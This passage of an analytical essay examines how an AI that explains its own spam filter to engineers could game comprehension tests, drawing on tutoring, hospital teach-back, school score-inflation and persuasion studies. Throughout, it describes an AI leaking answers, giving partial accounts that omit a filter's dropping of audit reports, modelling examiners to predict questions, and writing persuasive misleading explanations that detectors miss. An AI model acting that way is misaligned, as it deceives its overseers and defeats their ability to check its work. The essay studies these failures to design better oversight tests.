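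This is the unintended kind of coaching, and the evidence for it comes from an experiment. Leaking answers raised the student's score, so training made it more common, whether or not the tutor intended to deceive. The experiment also suggests that a modest penalty can greatly reduce leaks. With λ = 0.5, leaks fell by almost three-quarters compared with λ = 0, while the student's gain fell by about five points.

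The results are much weaker evidence of learning. The student was a language model that could still see the whole dialogue when it answered, and it was tested on the same problem it had just discussed, so it could copy the answer from the tutor's messages. Some of the 36.2 points must reflect copying, and perhaps some of the 21.2 points do too. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring real learning would take a later test on different problems, and that they had not tried the tutor with real students. A later tutor experiment removes the simplest way of copying by hiding the tutor's words before the test.

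People might respond to leaks differently. A student who sees a worked solution may forget the final number by the next day but remember the method, so students may still learn something from a dialogue that counts as a leak.

A tutor can also avoid leaking the answer and still teach badly. The researchers present one dialogue, from a tutor trained with λ = 0.75, as an example of good guidance. In the problem, someone pressed the square-root key instead of the square key and got 9. The tutor leads the student to the answer 81 and praises it for working this out alone. But 81 is the number the person typed in, so the correct answer is 81², or 6,561.

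The incentive is the part of the experiment most likely to carry over to engineers. Suppose a company trained its AI on engineers' test scores and used the same documents each time. An explanation that revealed what the filter does with those documents would earn a higher reward than one that taught the engineers to work it out, even if the AI had never been told to help them pass.

A penalty would discourage only the leaks that the judge can detect. Hase and colleagues also trained models to write explanations that helped the simulator, penalizing them whenever the simulator could read the answer from the explanation alone. In one case the share of leaking explanations fell only from 86% to 75%. An AI trained for longer might leak less, or it might keep the leaks that the judge misses, for the same reason that training on human approval keeps the errors that reviewers miss.

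## Partial accounts that fit predictable questions

An explanation can raise test scores without containing any of the answers, by giving the examinee a rule that works on the questions an examiner is likely to ask. If the rule fails on the cases that matter for deciding whether to use the method, the examinee can pass the test and still make the wrong decision.

### A rule that is right 99.5% of the time

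The AI's explanation of the filter amounts to "it drops spam". This doesn't reveal the answer for any particular document, so a check for leaks finds nothing. Taking the explanation away before the test makes no difference either, because the engineer can easily remember it. She still has to read each document and decide whether it is spam, but she does this well, so the only ordinary documents she gets wrong are the audit reports, which are 1 in every 200.

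Suppose an examiner picks 100 ordinary documents at random and sets the pass mark at 95. The engineer gets every audit report wrong. If she makes no other mistakes, she fails only when six or more of the documents are audit reports, which happens about once in 80,000 tests. Raising the pass mark to 98 hardly helps, since she still passes 98.6% of the time.

A wider prediction test may do no better, because an examiner who learned about the filter from the same explanation will tend to ask about spam.

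Test scores can even favour the partial account over a fuller one. Suppose the AI writes a second explanation, which says that the filter drops spam and many documents full of tables. Engineers who read it are right about the audit reports, but they wrongly expect the filter to drop some railway timetables and company accounts, so they average 98%. Readers of the short explanation average 99.5%. If the company chooses the explanation that produces the better scores, it will choose the one that leaves out the audit reports.

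### Choosing an explanation by its plausibility

Something besides the score therefore has to count against a bad account, and one candidate is people's sense of what is plausible. Beth Barnes describes a scheme that relies on this sense in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. The scheme came out of work with Paul Christiano at OpenAI and is meant to get AI systems to answer questions that people can't check, in the way people would answer them if they had learned from all the same data. Although it isn't a test of human understanding, it works by selecting an explanation and runs into the same difficulty.

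Her example is about dog breeds. One set of pictures is labeled by breed, and a second set is unlabeled. Every husky in the labeled set is on snow, but some in the unlabeled set are on grass. A program trained on the labeled set might learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. It might equally learn that a husky is any picture with a lot of white in the bottom half. Both rules fit the labeled set perfectly, but the second rule fails for huskies on grass.

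Barnes's scheme doesn't leave this choice to the program. It searches for a set of written instructions, z, that people could use to label pictures, and scores each candidate on its prior and its likelihood. The prior is how probable people think z is before they look at the pictures. The likelihood is how probable they think the correct label of each known picture is, assuming z is true.

score(z) = log P(z) + Σ log P(label | picture, z)

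The sum runs over all the pictures in the first set. People then use the best-scoring instructions to label a sample of the second set, and a model learns to imitate their labels. Nobody could give a probability for every z and every picture, so people only say which of a pair is more likely. Models trained on these comparisons estimate the rest.

Suppose people find the instruction about wolf-like dogs 1,000 times as plausible as the one about white pixels. Both make the known labels equally probable, so the instruction about wolf-like dogs scores higher solely because of its prior. Barnes hopes to eliminate the bad account this way.

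The same calculation gives the wrong result for the filter. The accounts "it drops spam" and "it drops spam and documents full of tables" fit equally well if the documents people have seen include no audit reports. People will probably find the first more plausible, because a spam filter is meant to drop spam, so the prior favors the worse account. With the huskies, people expected the truth, but the faults that matter most in an AI's method may well be ones that nobody expected.

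Data can correct the prior if they include cases where the two accounts predict different things. Suppose an engineer who assumes "it drops spam" gives a 1% chance that the filter will drop an audit report, but would give 90% if she assumed the fuller account. Each dropped audit report then multiplies the odds in favour of the fuller account by 90. Two of them multiply the odds by 8,100, which outweighs even a 1,000-to-one preference for the short account. An examiner who only counted right answers would see just two mistakes among several hundred answers. The examiner could learn more by asking engineers how confident they are and penalising confident mistakes heavily, although this helps only if the questions include an audit report.

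### When nobody can judge the account

Barnes also considers an explanation made of a neural network and notes on what its parts detect. One note might say that one unit responds to dogs' ears, and another that the final unit responds to huskies. Anyone who trusts the notes can label a new picture by running the network and reading off the result. But if somebody attached the note "husky" to a part that detects snow, the labels for the first set of pictures would be just as good.

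This case is harder than the rule about white pixels because the note sounds right. People expect a network that recognises huskies to have a husky detector. Barnes answers that people should judge the notes together with the network's structure. If they saw that a snow detector could set off the "husky detector" without any contribution from ears, tail or coat, they would reject the account.

They can do this only if they can follow the structure, and Barnes doubts that they always could. She writes that it isn't clear what kind of notes would let someone understand a computation well enough to judge its plausibility. Most people know roughly what makes a dog a husky, but far fewer would recognise a sensible account of how proteins fold. An engineer with no expectations about how a filter weighs vocabulary against layout will find many accounts of it equally plausible, so her prior won't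 help her choose between them. Her choice will depend entirely on the documents she happens to have seen.

Even an honest explainer may give only a partial account. Barnes points out that describing a breed in words is probably much harder than showing examples, and that a text containing everything a vision model knows would be extremely long. If an AI has only two pages to explain its filter, "it drops spam" may be the most useful thing it can fit in.

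*Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that using a long explanation takes much less effort than judging it. A person labeling a picture of a husky needs only the passages about similar dogs, but to judge whether the whole explanation is true, she has to consider all of it together. If it makes 1,000 independent claims and she is 99% sure of each, the probability that they are all true is about 1 in 23,000.

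Checking the claims a few at a time isn't enough, and the same post uses a four-sided die to show why. Suppose someone makes three claims about a single roll: that it was 1 or 2, that it was 1 or 3, and that it was 2 or 3. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. An explanation of the filter could contain a similar set:

- The filter drops nothing except spam.
- The filter drops every document that is mostly tables.
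- Some honest reports are mostly tables.

An engineer could read these claims on different pages, find each reasonable, and correctly answer a question about each. She would discover the contradiction only if she considered all three together, and a test that covers one claim at a time gives her no reason to do that.

Barnes was cautious about the scheme. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes her as later saying on a podcast that she and her colleagues had nothing in mind "that actually seems like it would work", though she thought it was the right sort of direction. Rewarding an explainer for plausible accounts also risks merely making it more persuasive.

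### Teach-back from a supplied summary

Asking the engineer to explain the whole method herself may not solve this, because she can pass by rewording a summary instead of putting the pieces together. Suppose the AI's explanation ends, "The filter looks for signs of mass-produced text, such as repeated phrases and long price lists, and removes it." She writes, "It spots stuff that somebody has churned out in bulk, because the same wording and lots of prices keep turning up, and throws it away." She has changed nearly every word, but every idea comes from the summary, in the same order.

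Hospitals use teach-back with patients, and researchers there have compared it with what patients later remember and do. If a patient gets something wrong, the nurse explains it again and asks the patient to explain it back again, until the answer is right. Rosa, Nardin and colleagues (2026), in *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease*, stress that this is a way to improve communication, not a test of the patient. Nearly every patient eventually passes, so a pass alone is weak evidence of understanding.

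*The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information* (Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues, 2020) reports on 483 patients leaving an emergency department in Delft, the Netherlands. The first 239 had the usual talk with a doctor. The next 244 also had a teach-back conversation with a nurse, which took less than two minutes on average. A researcher then asked the patients about their diagnosis, treatment and follow-up appointments, and about the symptoms that should bring them back to a doctor. The table gives the share of patients whose answer was incomplete on at least one topic.

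| | Usual talk | With teach-back |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately afterwards | 49.0% | 11.9% |
| After two to four days | 53.1% | 34.1% |

So teach-back's advantage shrank from 37 points to 19 within days. The researcher's immediate questions covered the same four topics the nurse had just gone through with the patient, so the 11.9% must partly reflect rehearsal. Teach-back still did better in the later figures, although the study was neither randomised nor blinded.

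One detail of the scoring closely resembles the missing audit reports. The researcher didn't ask patients about topics the doctor hadn't mentioned. Doctors told only 63% of patients which symptoms should bring them back, and the others could still get a perfect score for understanding without knowing when to return.

A randomised study found that knowledge lasted longer. Tran, Bennett and colleagues (2019), in *‘Teach-back’ is a simple communication tool that improves disease knowledge*, gave 70 people with chronic hepatitis B a questionnaire of 23 true-or-false statements. The teach-back group's median score rose from 19 to 23 right after the session and was still 22 a month later, while the control group's stayed close to 19. But the teach-back group had a dedicated lesson of about 15 minutes on the questionnaire's four subject areas, while the control group had an ordinary appointment,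 so the lesson alone might have produced much of the gain. Nineteen of the 70 also dropped out before the last questionnaire. *The Effect of the Teach-Back Method on Knowledge, Performance, Readmission* found that heart-failure patients still knew more and looked after themselves better three months after leaving hospital.

But remembering the right answer doesn't guarantee a better outcome. White (2011), in *Inpatient Education of Heart Failure Patients*, followed 276 patients with an average age of 80. Nurses taught each patient for an average of 34 minutes, then asked four fixed questions, such as the name of their water pill and which salty foods to avoid. The patients also received handouts that matched the questions. In hospital, 84.4% answered at least three correctly. About a week after discharge, 77.1% of the 188 who took part in a follow-up call did.

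Nearly everyone could still name salty foods, but the share who knew how much weight gain to report to a doctor fell from 86% to 75%, and that knowledge might prevent an emergency. Within 30 days, 14.6% of the patients who had passed in hospital were readmitted, compared with 16.3% of those who had failed, a difference that could easily be chance. With only 41 readmissions in total, the study would probably have missed a modest benefit too, and it had no comparison group without teach-back.

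People can also keep up a routine after forgetting facts they learned with it. In one of the 18 studies that Rosa and colleagues reviewed, people learned to check their own pulse for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Immediately afterwards, 93% could name at least one symptom. Three weeks later only 44.7% could, but 94.7% were still checking their pulse every day. This may be good enough for a patient, because the routine itself protects him. An engineer who has to approve a filter has no such routine to rely on, so she needs to remember what the filter does and work out what follows from that.

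Teach-back can also make people feel they understand more without measurably improving what they know. Lindblom, Ytterberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Use of Teach Back at Hospital Discharge to Support Self-Management*, compared 17 stroke patients who had teach-back and a structured discharge letter with 21 who had neither. A week later, the first group felt they understood their medicines better. But they were no better at saying which medicines were new or why they took them, and they didn't report taking them more reliably. With so few patients and no random assignment, the study could have missed a real difference.

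The hospital results don't show patients gaming a test. The nurses wanted them to understand and gained nothing from a false pass. For engineers, the results are mainly a warning that a teach-back minutes after the lesson overstates what people will remember, and that marking it against the lesson hides whatever the lesson left out. An examiner could instead ask engineers for the account a week later, without the summary in front of them, and then ask what it implies about a document that the summary never mentioned.

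### Score inflation in schools

Schools offer a closer precedent because teachers often have a stake in the scores. In the United States, results on "high-stakes" tests can affect teachers and schools as well as pupils. Researchers use the term "score inflation" when results on such a test rise by more than pupils' knowledge of the subject.

In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) gave third graders in a large, poor urban school district an unfamiliar test that covered the same content as the district's usual one. The pupils appeared to know much less reading and mathematics on the unfamiliar test than on the usual one. If the usual scores had reflected how well they could read and do arithmetic, they should have done about as well on any fair test of the same content.

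Other comparisons gave similar results. In 1990, Linn and two other researchers found that the scores reported by states and districts were rising faster than results on the National Assessment, whose questions schools don't see in advance. In Texas, the research organisation RAND gave three other tests to pupils in 20 elementary schools and compared the results with scores on the state's own test. RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* concluded that there were serious questions about whether the gains on the state test were valid.

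Test scores can be inflated without anyone cheating. *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing*, an essay by one of Koretz's co-authors in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that when tests covered only simple skills, teachers did not spend time on more demanding kinds of thinking. What they taught was presumably true and useful, but it was a partial account of the subject, and the test determined which part they taught.

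*Source of Lake Wobegon* disputes that high stakes cause inflated scores and calls the evidence thin. It objects that the 1991 study was a quasi-experiment, in which pupils were not randomly assigned to high or low stakes, and that the study did not identify the district or the tests. The objection to the causal claim is reasonable, and the study is hard to check without those names. But the comparison with engineers depends only on the more modest finding that people can do well on a familiar test and much worse on an unfamiliar test of the same content.

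The stakes still matter when a company tries out its test. A handbook chapter, *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026), credits Koretz and Laura Hamilton with showing that evidence collected when little depends on a test is inadequate to support using it for accountability. Suppose the company tries its test on engineers who have read explanations by colleagues, and finds that those who pass understand more. This would be weak evidence about what a pass means once engineers have to pass before an AI's method goes into use.

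The company could compare two tests in much the same way, giving its engineers one like those it has used before and another written by somebody who has never seen the earlier tests. If they score 98% on the first and 70% on the second, and the second is no harder for people who understand the filter, then much of the 98% came from preparing for familiar questions. School researchers have also tried adding a few unfamiliar questions, called audit items, to the regular test.

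But a second test works in schools because people broadly agree on what eight-year-olds should learn, whatever their teacher covered. No one has a similar list of what engineers should know about the filter. The AI designed it and wrote the account of it, so an outsider who sets a new test from that account will probably ask about spam again. The engineers then score 98% on both tests, and the company wrongly concludes that they understand the filter.

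An AI might also have more information than teachers, who can use past papers to guess what will come up next. It could study those papers too, but it might also be able to model the examiner. If it has read her earlier reports, it may be able to predict what she will think of asking. If the examiner is a language model, the AI could have a copy of that model write 1,000 questions about the filter before writing the explanation. If none of them concern audit reports, the AI can leave audit reports out of the explanation at almost no risk to the engineers' scores. It would already be familiar with the kind of questions in a new test from the same examiner, even though the engineers would not.

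## Persuasive explanations and the feeling of understanding

Suppose an engineer reads the AI's explanation of the spam filter and then predicts the filter's output better, believes that the company should use it, and feels that she understands how it works. An explanation can have any one of these effects without the others. A list of 200 documents with the filter's verdicts would improve her predictions without making her feel that she understands it. A respected expert's recommendation might convince her that the filter is good without teaching her how it works. A clear, friendly but wrong account could make her feel that she understands the filter while making her predictions worse.

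### Two videos about force

The best evidence that people can feel they understand something when they don't comes from a study of physics videos that didn't involve AI. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* (Kulgemeyer and Wittwer, 2022) randomly assigned 149 trainee primary-school teachers at a German university to watch one of two videos about force. One video correctly taught that a force makes an object accelerate and that an object needs no force to keep moving at a constant speed. The other taught two common misconceptions, that an object needs force to keep moving and that it carries a store of force which runs out. Both videos lasted just over two minutes and used the same pictures, speaker and golf-ball example.

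The students took the same nine multiple-choice questions before and after the video. Each question had two options that fit the accepted physics and two that fit the misconceptions, so the researchers could score every answer sheet against both views. Afterward, the researchers also asked the students whether the video was correct and easy to follow, whether they now understood force, and whether they needed to learn more about it.

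| | Correct video | Misleading video |
|---|---|---|
| Score for accepted physics, before → after | 45% → 63% | 48% → 50% |
| Score for the misconceptions, before → after | 33% → 35% | 34% → 65% |
| Belief of having understood (1 is strongest, 5 weakest) | 1.71 | 1.66 |

Students who watched the misleading video learned almost no physics, but they showed no significant difference from the others in how confident they were that they had understood. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer had expected them to be more confident, because the misconceptions fit everyday experience. Most of the students knew little physics beforehand, and they all came from one course. An experienced engineer might be harder to mislead about a filter, although a filter that an AI has just designed is new to her too.

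Which group did better depended on the answer key. Viewers of the misleading video scored 50% when marked against the facts, compared with 63% for the others, but 65% when marked against what that video taught, compared with 35%. An examiner who takes the answer key from the explainer's account can therefore reward people for believing something false. The company can avoid this for keep-or-drop questions by running the filter. But if the question is why the filter drops a certain page, the explainer's account may be the only answer key available.

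### The illusion of explanatory depth

People overestimate their understanding even when nobody has misled them. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 experiment in which the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil measured this. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zips and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation of the mechanism, answered a question that required knowing it, and read an expert's account. Then they rated themselves again.

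In several versions of the experiment, people rated their understanding of a mechanism lower after trying to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so it isn't only general overconfidence.

One possible cause is that people confuse knowing what a thing does with knowing how it does it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a speaker who asks, "How does this work?" They want instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. An engineer who knows that the filter drops spam could easily mistake this for knowing how it chooses documents.

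Researchers have found the illusion in experts as well as novices. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that it may also affect scientists at work. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI, and that trusting the source could make this worse. That seems plausible for engineers who can ask the AI about its filter at any time, but it is a conjecture.

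In a teach-back, an engineer who can reword the AI's summary may never notice a gap in her understanding. People who tried to explain a zip did notice that they couldn't, but they had to explain it from their own knowledge, before they saw the expert's explanation. The engineer is more likely to notice a gap if the examiner asks about a step that the summary skips, such as how the filter recognises a price list.

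Even if an engineer feels less sure after a teach-back, she may have become more modest in general without finding out what she doesn't know about the filter. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* found that people also lose confidence in their understanding of one phenomenon after explaining an unrelated one.

### Where persuasion can change a result

Persuasion does not by itself improve predictions that an examiner marks against facts. If the filter drops an audit report, the engineer's prediction that it would keep the report is wrong, however sure she was. A persuasive explanation can raise her score by getting her to rely on a rule she would otherwise have doubted, but only on questions where the rule is right.

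Other kinds of marking give persuasion more room:

- **Self-report.** If a form asks the engineer how well she understands the filter, a confident wrong account may earn the same answer as a correct one, as it did with the physics students.
- **Resemblance to the explanation.** A marker who has read the AI's account and found it convincing will probably find an engineer's paraphrase of it convincing as well.
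- **Judgement.** Nobody can look up the answer to "Is this filter safe to use?" An engineer who believes the explanation will say yes, and so will a marker who believes it.

Persuasion can also affect what people do outside the test. An engineer who feels she understands the filter has little reason to read the documents it dropped or to ask the AI another question. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer similarly worry that pupils who have watched a misleading video may see no point in the lesson that would correct it.

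A persuasive explanation may also help people explain away a wrong prediction. Suppose the engineer predicts that the filter will keep an audit report, but the filter drops it. If she is convinced that the filter drops only spam, she may decide that this report was badly formatted. An automatic marking program would still mark her prediction wrong, but a committee that discusses the results with her might accept the excuse. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends that scientists preregister their studies, which means writing down predictions and methods before seeing the data. Before the test, the engineer could similarly write down how many dropped audit reports would show that her account of the filter is wrong.

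### Experiments with deceptive explanations

Most experiments on deceptive explanations measure whether people believe or trust an AI's verdict. Their results are better evidence of how engineers would answer "Is this filter safe?" than of how well they would predict the filter's output.

Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, showed 25 film reviews to each of 200 people recruited online. A program had classified each review as positive or negative and highlighted the words that supported its classification. For some reviews, the researchers reversed the classification and highlighted words that supported the reversed one. Participants then rated their agreement that the classification was correct, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

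After people who had rushed or given the same answer every time were excluded, 140 participants remained. Average agreement was 3.74 with the real verdicts and 3.58 with the reversed ones. The difference was statistically significant but very small, even though people could read the review and judge it for themselves. But nobody saw a reversed verdict without highlighted words, so the explanations may have contributed little to people's agreement with the reversed verdicts.

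*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) later separated the two in an experiment with 589 people. Each person rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI gave its verdict, which was sometimes wrong, and the person could revise the rating. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason for it, which the researchers had generated with GPT-3, an early model by current standards.

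Wrong verdicts without a reason raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding deceptive explanations increased these shifts by 0.32 and 0.72 points. The explanations made the deception considerably more effective, but the verdict alone accounted for about 70% of the total shift. An engineer who reads "this filter is safe" may therefore be mostly convinced before she reads the reasons.

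Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This doesn't necessarily mean that deceptive explanations are more convincing, because people who already thought a true headline was probably true could raise their ratings only a little when the AI agreed with them, but could lower them a lot when it disagreed.

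Participants gave less credence to explanations whose reasons failed to support the verdict. This would protect an engineer from "the filter is safe because it runs quickly", but not from "the filter is safe because it removes nothing but spam", where the logic is fine but the premise is false. People who scored well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers did not do measurably better.

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) asked over 200 people how much they trusted an AI's answers. People trusted wrong answers whose explanations were framed to be persuasive almost as much as correct ones. Explanations were most persuasive when they resembled expert writing, with citations or statistics, a neutral tone and the kind of reasoning usual in the field. This is a problem for schemes such as imitative generalisation, which rely on people's sense of what is plausible. People were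 less vulnerable in mathematics and law than in medicine and business, and it isn't obvious which of these fields a training filter most resembles.

None of these experiments tested whether people could apply what they had read to a new case.

### AI against expert persuaders

Current models are also much better at persuasion than GPT-3 was. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, using models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

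The AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours, and they could win up to £1,000. In a separate experiment, people gave an average of almost 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity after talking to the AI than after talking to professional fundraisers.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. After the debaters had practised against the AI for two four-hour sessions, it still beat them by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to messages as short and slow as a debater's. The limit also cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and people's ratings of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100.

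People's feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Their suspicion that their partner had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated with the share of inaccurate claims (r = 0.05).

Hackenburg and colleagues studied political opinions rather than understanding of something like a filter, and they didn't test what people had learned. But the results suggest that a long explanation full of specific claims could make an engineer feel well informed whether or not the claims are true. The company could limit the explanation's length, but that would leave less room for audit reports.

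Waiting might help with questions of judgement. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But an engineer who waits that long before deciding on a filter will also forget much of what she correctly learned about it.

### Training and assistance against manipulation

If AI systems can learn to persuade, perhaps they can also help people to resist. *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022) sets out a way of doing this:

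1. Train a "persuader" AI to convince people of statements that the researchers know to be true or false, by manipulation if that works.
2. Have an "analyser" AI study the conversations and describe the techniques in terms that people can understand.
3. Teach people these techniques, and train a "detector" AI to flag them.
4. Train the persuader again, this time against people who have the detector's help, and repeat until it stops finding new techniques.

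The company would then use the detector but never the persuader. An engineer reading the AI's explanation might see a note that one paragraph cites statistics irrelevant to the filter. The essay also proposes rewarding AIs for techniques that work much better for true claims than for false ones. One such technique would be inviting the engineer to test the filter on a document she chooses.

The essay reports no experiment, and the evidence from related experiments is mixed. Simple warnings seem to do little. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive. Danry and colleagues describe two more promising results. In one experiment, people relied less on an AI's advice about food when the researchers limited their access to it and made them think for themselves first, though they found this more demanding. In the other, people who got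 an AI's information as questions were better at spotting logically flawed statements than people who got explanations from an AI that was always right.

A company could copy the food experiment by having engineers write down what they expect the filter to do before they read about it. Using questions from an AI is riskier because, as Danry and colleagues point out, a deceptive AI could ask misleading ones. The easiest AI to use would be the one that wrote the explanation.

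Any test of such a defence has to count both how often people approve harmful work and how often they reject sound work. Suppose untrained engineers approve 95 of 100 sound filters and 90 of 100 harmful ones. After a course on manipulation, they approve 50 of the sound filters and 45 of the harmful ones. They approve half as many harmful filters because the course has made them more suspicious of all filters, but they are no better at telling the two kinds apart. They judge 105 of the 200 correctly both before and after the course. Fan and colleagues saw something like this on a small scale. People who repeatedly caught misleading explanations gradually trusted the AI less, and a run of honest explanations restored their trust.

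A detector also has trouble with what an explanation leaves out. The 2022 essay concedes that its method can't catch an AI that undermines a group by tactically saying nothing good about it. The AI's account of the filter, "It drops spam", also leaves something out, and it contains no flattery, false statistics or bad logic for a detector to flag.

Schneider and colleagues trained programs to detect altered explanations, using labelled examples of honest and altered ones. The programs were right over 90% of the time when the alterations were large, but rarely more than 60% of the time when they were slight, where guessing would have scored 50%. They also proved that some deceptions are undetectable without knowledge of the subject. If an AI consistently calls cats dogs and dogs cats, and gives matching reasons, only someone who already knows what a cat is can catch it.

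Their other, more encouraging proof shows that if two inputs differ in only one feature and the system treats them differently, then that feature matters, even if this contradicts the explanation. An engineer could take an audit report, rewrite its tables as sentences and run both versions through the filter. If the filter drops only the version with tables, she knows that tables count against a document, however persuasive the explanation was, but she has to think of testing tables first.

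The 2022 essay suggests a similar check on an AI's stated reasons. Suppose the AI says it made the filter penalise tables because much of the company's spam consists of price lists. The company could give a copy of the AI the same task with a collection of text in which no spam contains tables. If the copy still makes its filter penalise tables, the stated reason is probably false. In a second run, the company could leave the price lists in and take out the audit reports. If the copy stops penalising tables, the AI was probably targeting the reports. The company can design the first run from the AI's stated reason alone, but it can design the second only if somebody suspects that audit reports are the target.

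## Held-out questions

An explainer can coach people only for questions that it has seen or can guess. A held-out question is one that the explainer could neither see nor guess when it wrote the explanation. Examiners often use questions that are new but that the explainer may still be able to guess, which prevents only some kinds of coaching.

### Unseen, unpredictable and different in kind

Suppose the AI's explanation discusses an advert for cut-price watches, and the examiner asks about an advert for cut-price handbags that appeared online yesterday. Because the question is new, the AI can't have put the answer in its explanation, and memorising the filter's verdicts on 200 older documents doesn't help the engineer. But an engineer who knows only that the filter "drops spam" still answers correctly, so a partial account works as well on unseen questions as on old ones.

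A question is unpredictable if the explainer couldn't tell what it would be about. Suppose the examiner sorts documents into 50 types, one of which is audit reports. After the AI has finished its explanation, she picks three types at random and asks ten questions about each. If the explanation is wrong about audit reports, its readers have a 6% chance of losing a third of their marks. If she draws three types separately for each of 20 engineers, there is a 71% chance that at least one is asked about audit reports. If she instead drew 100 ordinary documents at random, the AI couldn't predict any single document, but it could predict that its readers would lose about half a mark out of 100 on audit reports.

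A question can also differ in kind from what the explanation taught. For example, if the explanation tells engineers what the filter drops, the examiner might ask what they would change to make it keep a certain railway timetable. Engineers can work out an answer if they know how the filter weighs tables, but not if they know only that it drops spam.

Held-out questions limit coaching only if their topics are unpredictable or they differ in kind from the questions the AI expected. A coached engineer has learned a rule narrower than the method, and it works equally well on the expected questions and on new ones of the same kind. If the AI can't predict the topic, leaving anything out of its explanation is risky. A question of a different kind requires knowledge that the narrow rule doesn't contain. But if every test ends with "How would you repair it?", the AI can supply a stock answer to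 that too.

### How a question bank wears out

Writing a new test every time is a lot of work, so examiners often draw questions from a bank. If the bank holds 500 questions and each test uses 50 at random, about 65% of the questions have appeared at least once after ten tests, and about 90% after 22. Used questions can then leak: engineers talk about what came up, somebody pastes a question into a conversation with the AI to get the answer, or the company shows the AI old tests to help it write clearer explanations.

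A bank of held-out questions can become less reliable with reuse, even if nobody reveals a question. Suppose the AI writes 20 explanations, and readers of any of them would get 80% of all possible questions right. Each explanation happens to suit some questions better than others, which typically shifts its score on a fixed set of 100 questions by about four points. The best of the 20 would then score about 87%. The company chooses that one, although its readers would still get only 80% on fresh questions. Training an AI on the scores would repeat this selection many times, each time favouring explanations that happen to suit the bank.

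Keep-or-drop questions are easy to replace, because the examiner can run the filter on any new document. A question about what a model will lack after training on the filtered text requires two training runs, so the company will be tempted to reuse it. The company would do better to save such questions for the final decision and never use them to choose between explanations.

### Audit items

A separate, unfamiliar test can expose score inflation in schools, but pupils may not try as hard on a test that doesn't count. Daniel Koretz and Anton Béguin proposed mixing audit items with the regular questions. Pupils then answer both kinds of question in one sitting, with the same reason to do well on each.

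An audit item covers the same content as a regular item but avoids the features that make the regular item easy to prepare for. For instance, if the regular geometry question always shows a triangle lying on its longest side, the audit item might show it rotated. Pupils who have only learned to handle the usual picture should do worse on the audit item.

For the filter, the company could mix ten audit items with 40 regular questions. If engineers who read the AI's explanation get 96% of the regular questions and 71% of the audit items right, the 25-point gap might only mean that the audit items are harder. The company also needs scores from people the explanation can't have coached, such as engineers who studied the filter's code and decisions without reading the explanation. If they get 88% and 82%, the audit items are about six points harder, and the other 19 points are a sign of coaching.

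Audit items are better for detecting that an explanation coaches its readers than for detecting that a particular engineer was coached. Someone who would get 80% of such items right in the long run will usually get anywhere from six to ten out of ten, so one person's score is weak evidence. Forty engineers give 400 answers, which is plenty for judging the explanation they all read. But those answers cover only ten questions, so the examiner has to check that one or two odd questions don't account for the whole gap. She also has to replace the audit items regularly, or the AI will learn what they look like.

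### How many questions it takes

If an explanation teaches the wrong answer for a share f of the cases, and an examiner draws n cases at random, the probability that the test misses the error altogether is:

P(miss) = (1 − f)^n

The AI's explanation is wrong about audit reports, which make up 1 in 200 ordinary documents. A test of 100 random ordinary documents has a 61% chance (0.995^100) of including no audit reports. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the examiner needs 598 documents, which would take an engineer about ten hours at a minute each.

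If the examiner can find a group of documents in which 1 in 10 is an audit report, 50 questions drawn from that group are enough to detect the error. The probability that none of them involves an audit report is 0.9^50, or about 0.005.

The saving in questions comes from knowing which groups to ask about. Suppose the examiner sorts ordinary documents into 20 equal groups, and audit reports make up a tenth of one group and appear in no other. If she doesn't know which group it is and takes 50 documents from each, she needs 1,000 questions to reduce the probability of missing the error to 0.5%. A plain random sample of 1,000 would miss it with probability 0.7%, so sorting gains her almost nothing. If she has reason to suspect only four of the groups, she needs only 200 questions.

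Even if she doesn't suspect audit reports, she can sometimes narrow the search, for example by running an unrelated spam detector on everything the AI's filter drops and keeping only what the detector doesn't flag. When spam and ordinary documents are equally common, the filter drops 200 pieces of spam for every audit report. A detector that catches 95% of the spam leaves ten pieces of spam for every audit report, so about 1 in 11 of the remaining documents is an audit report. This fails if the detector also flags tables as spam.

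### What a pass mark hides

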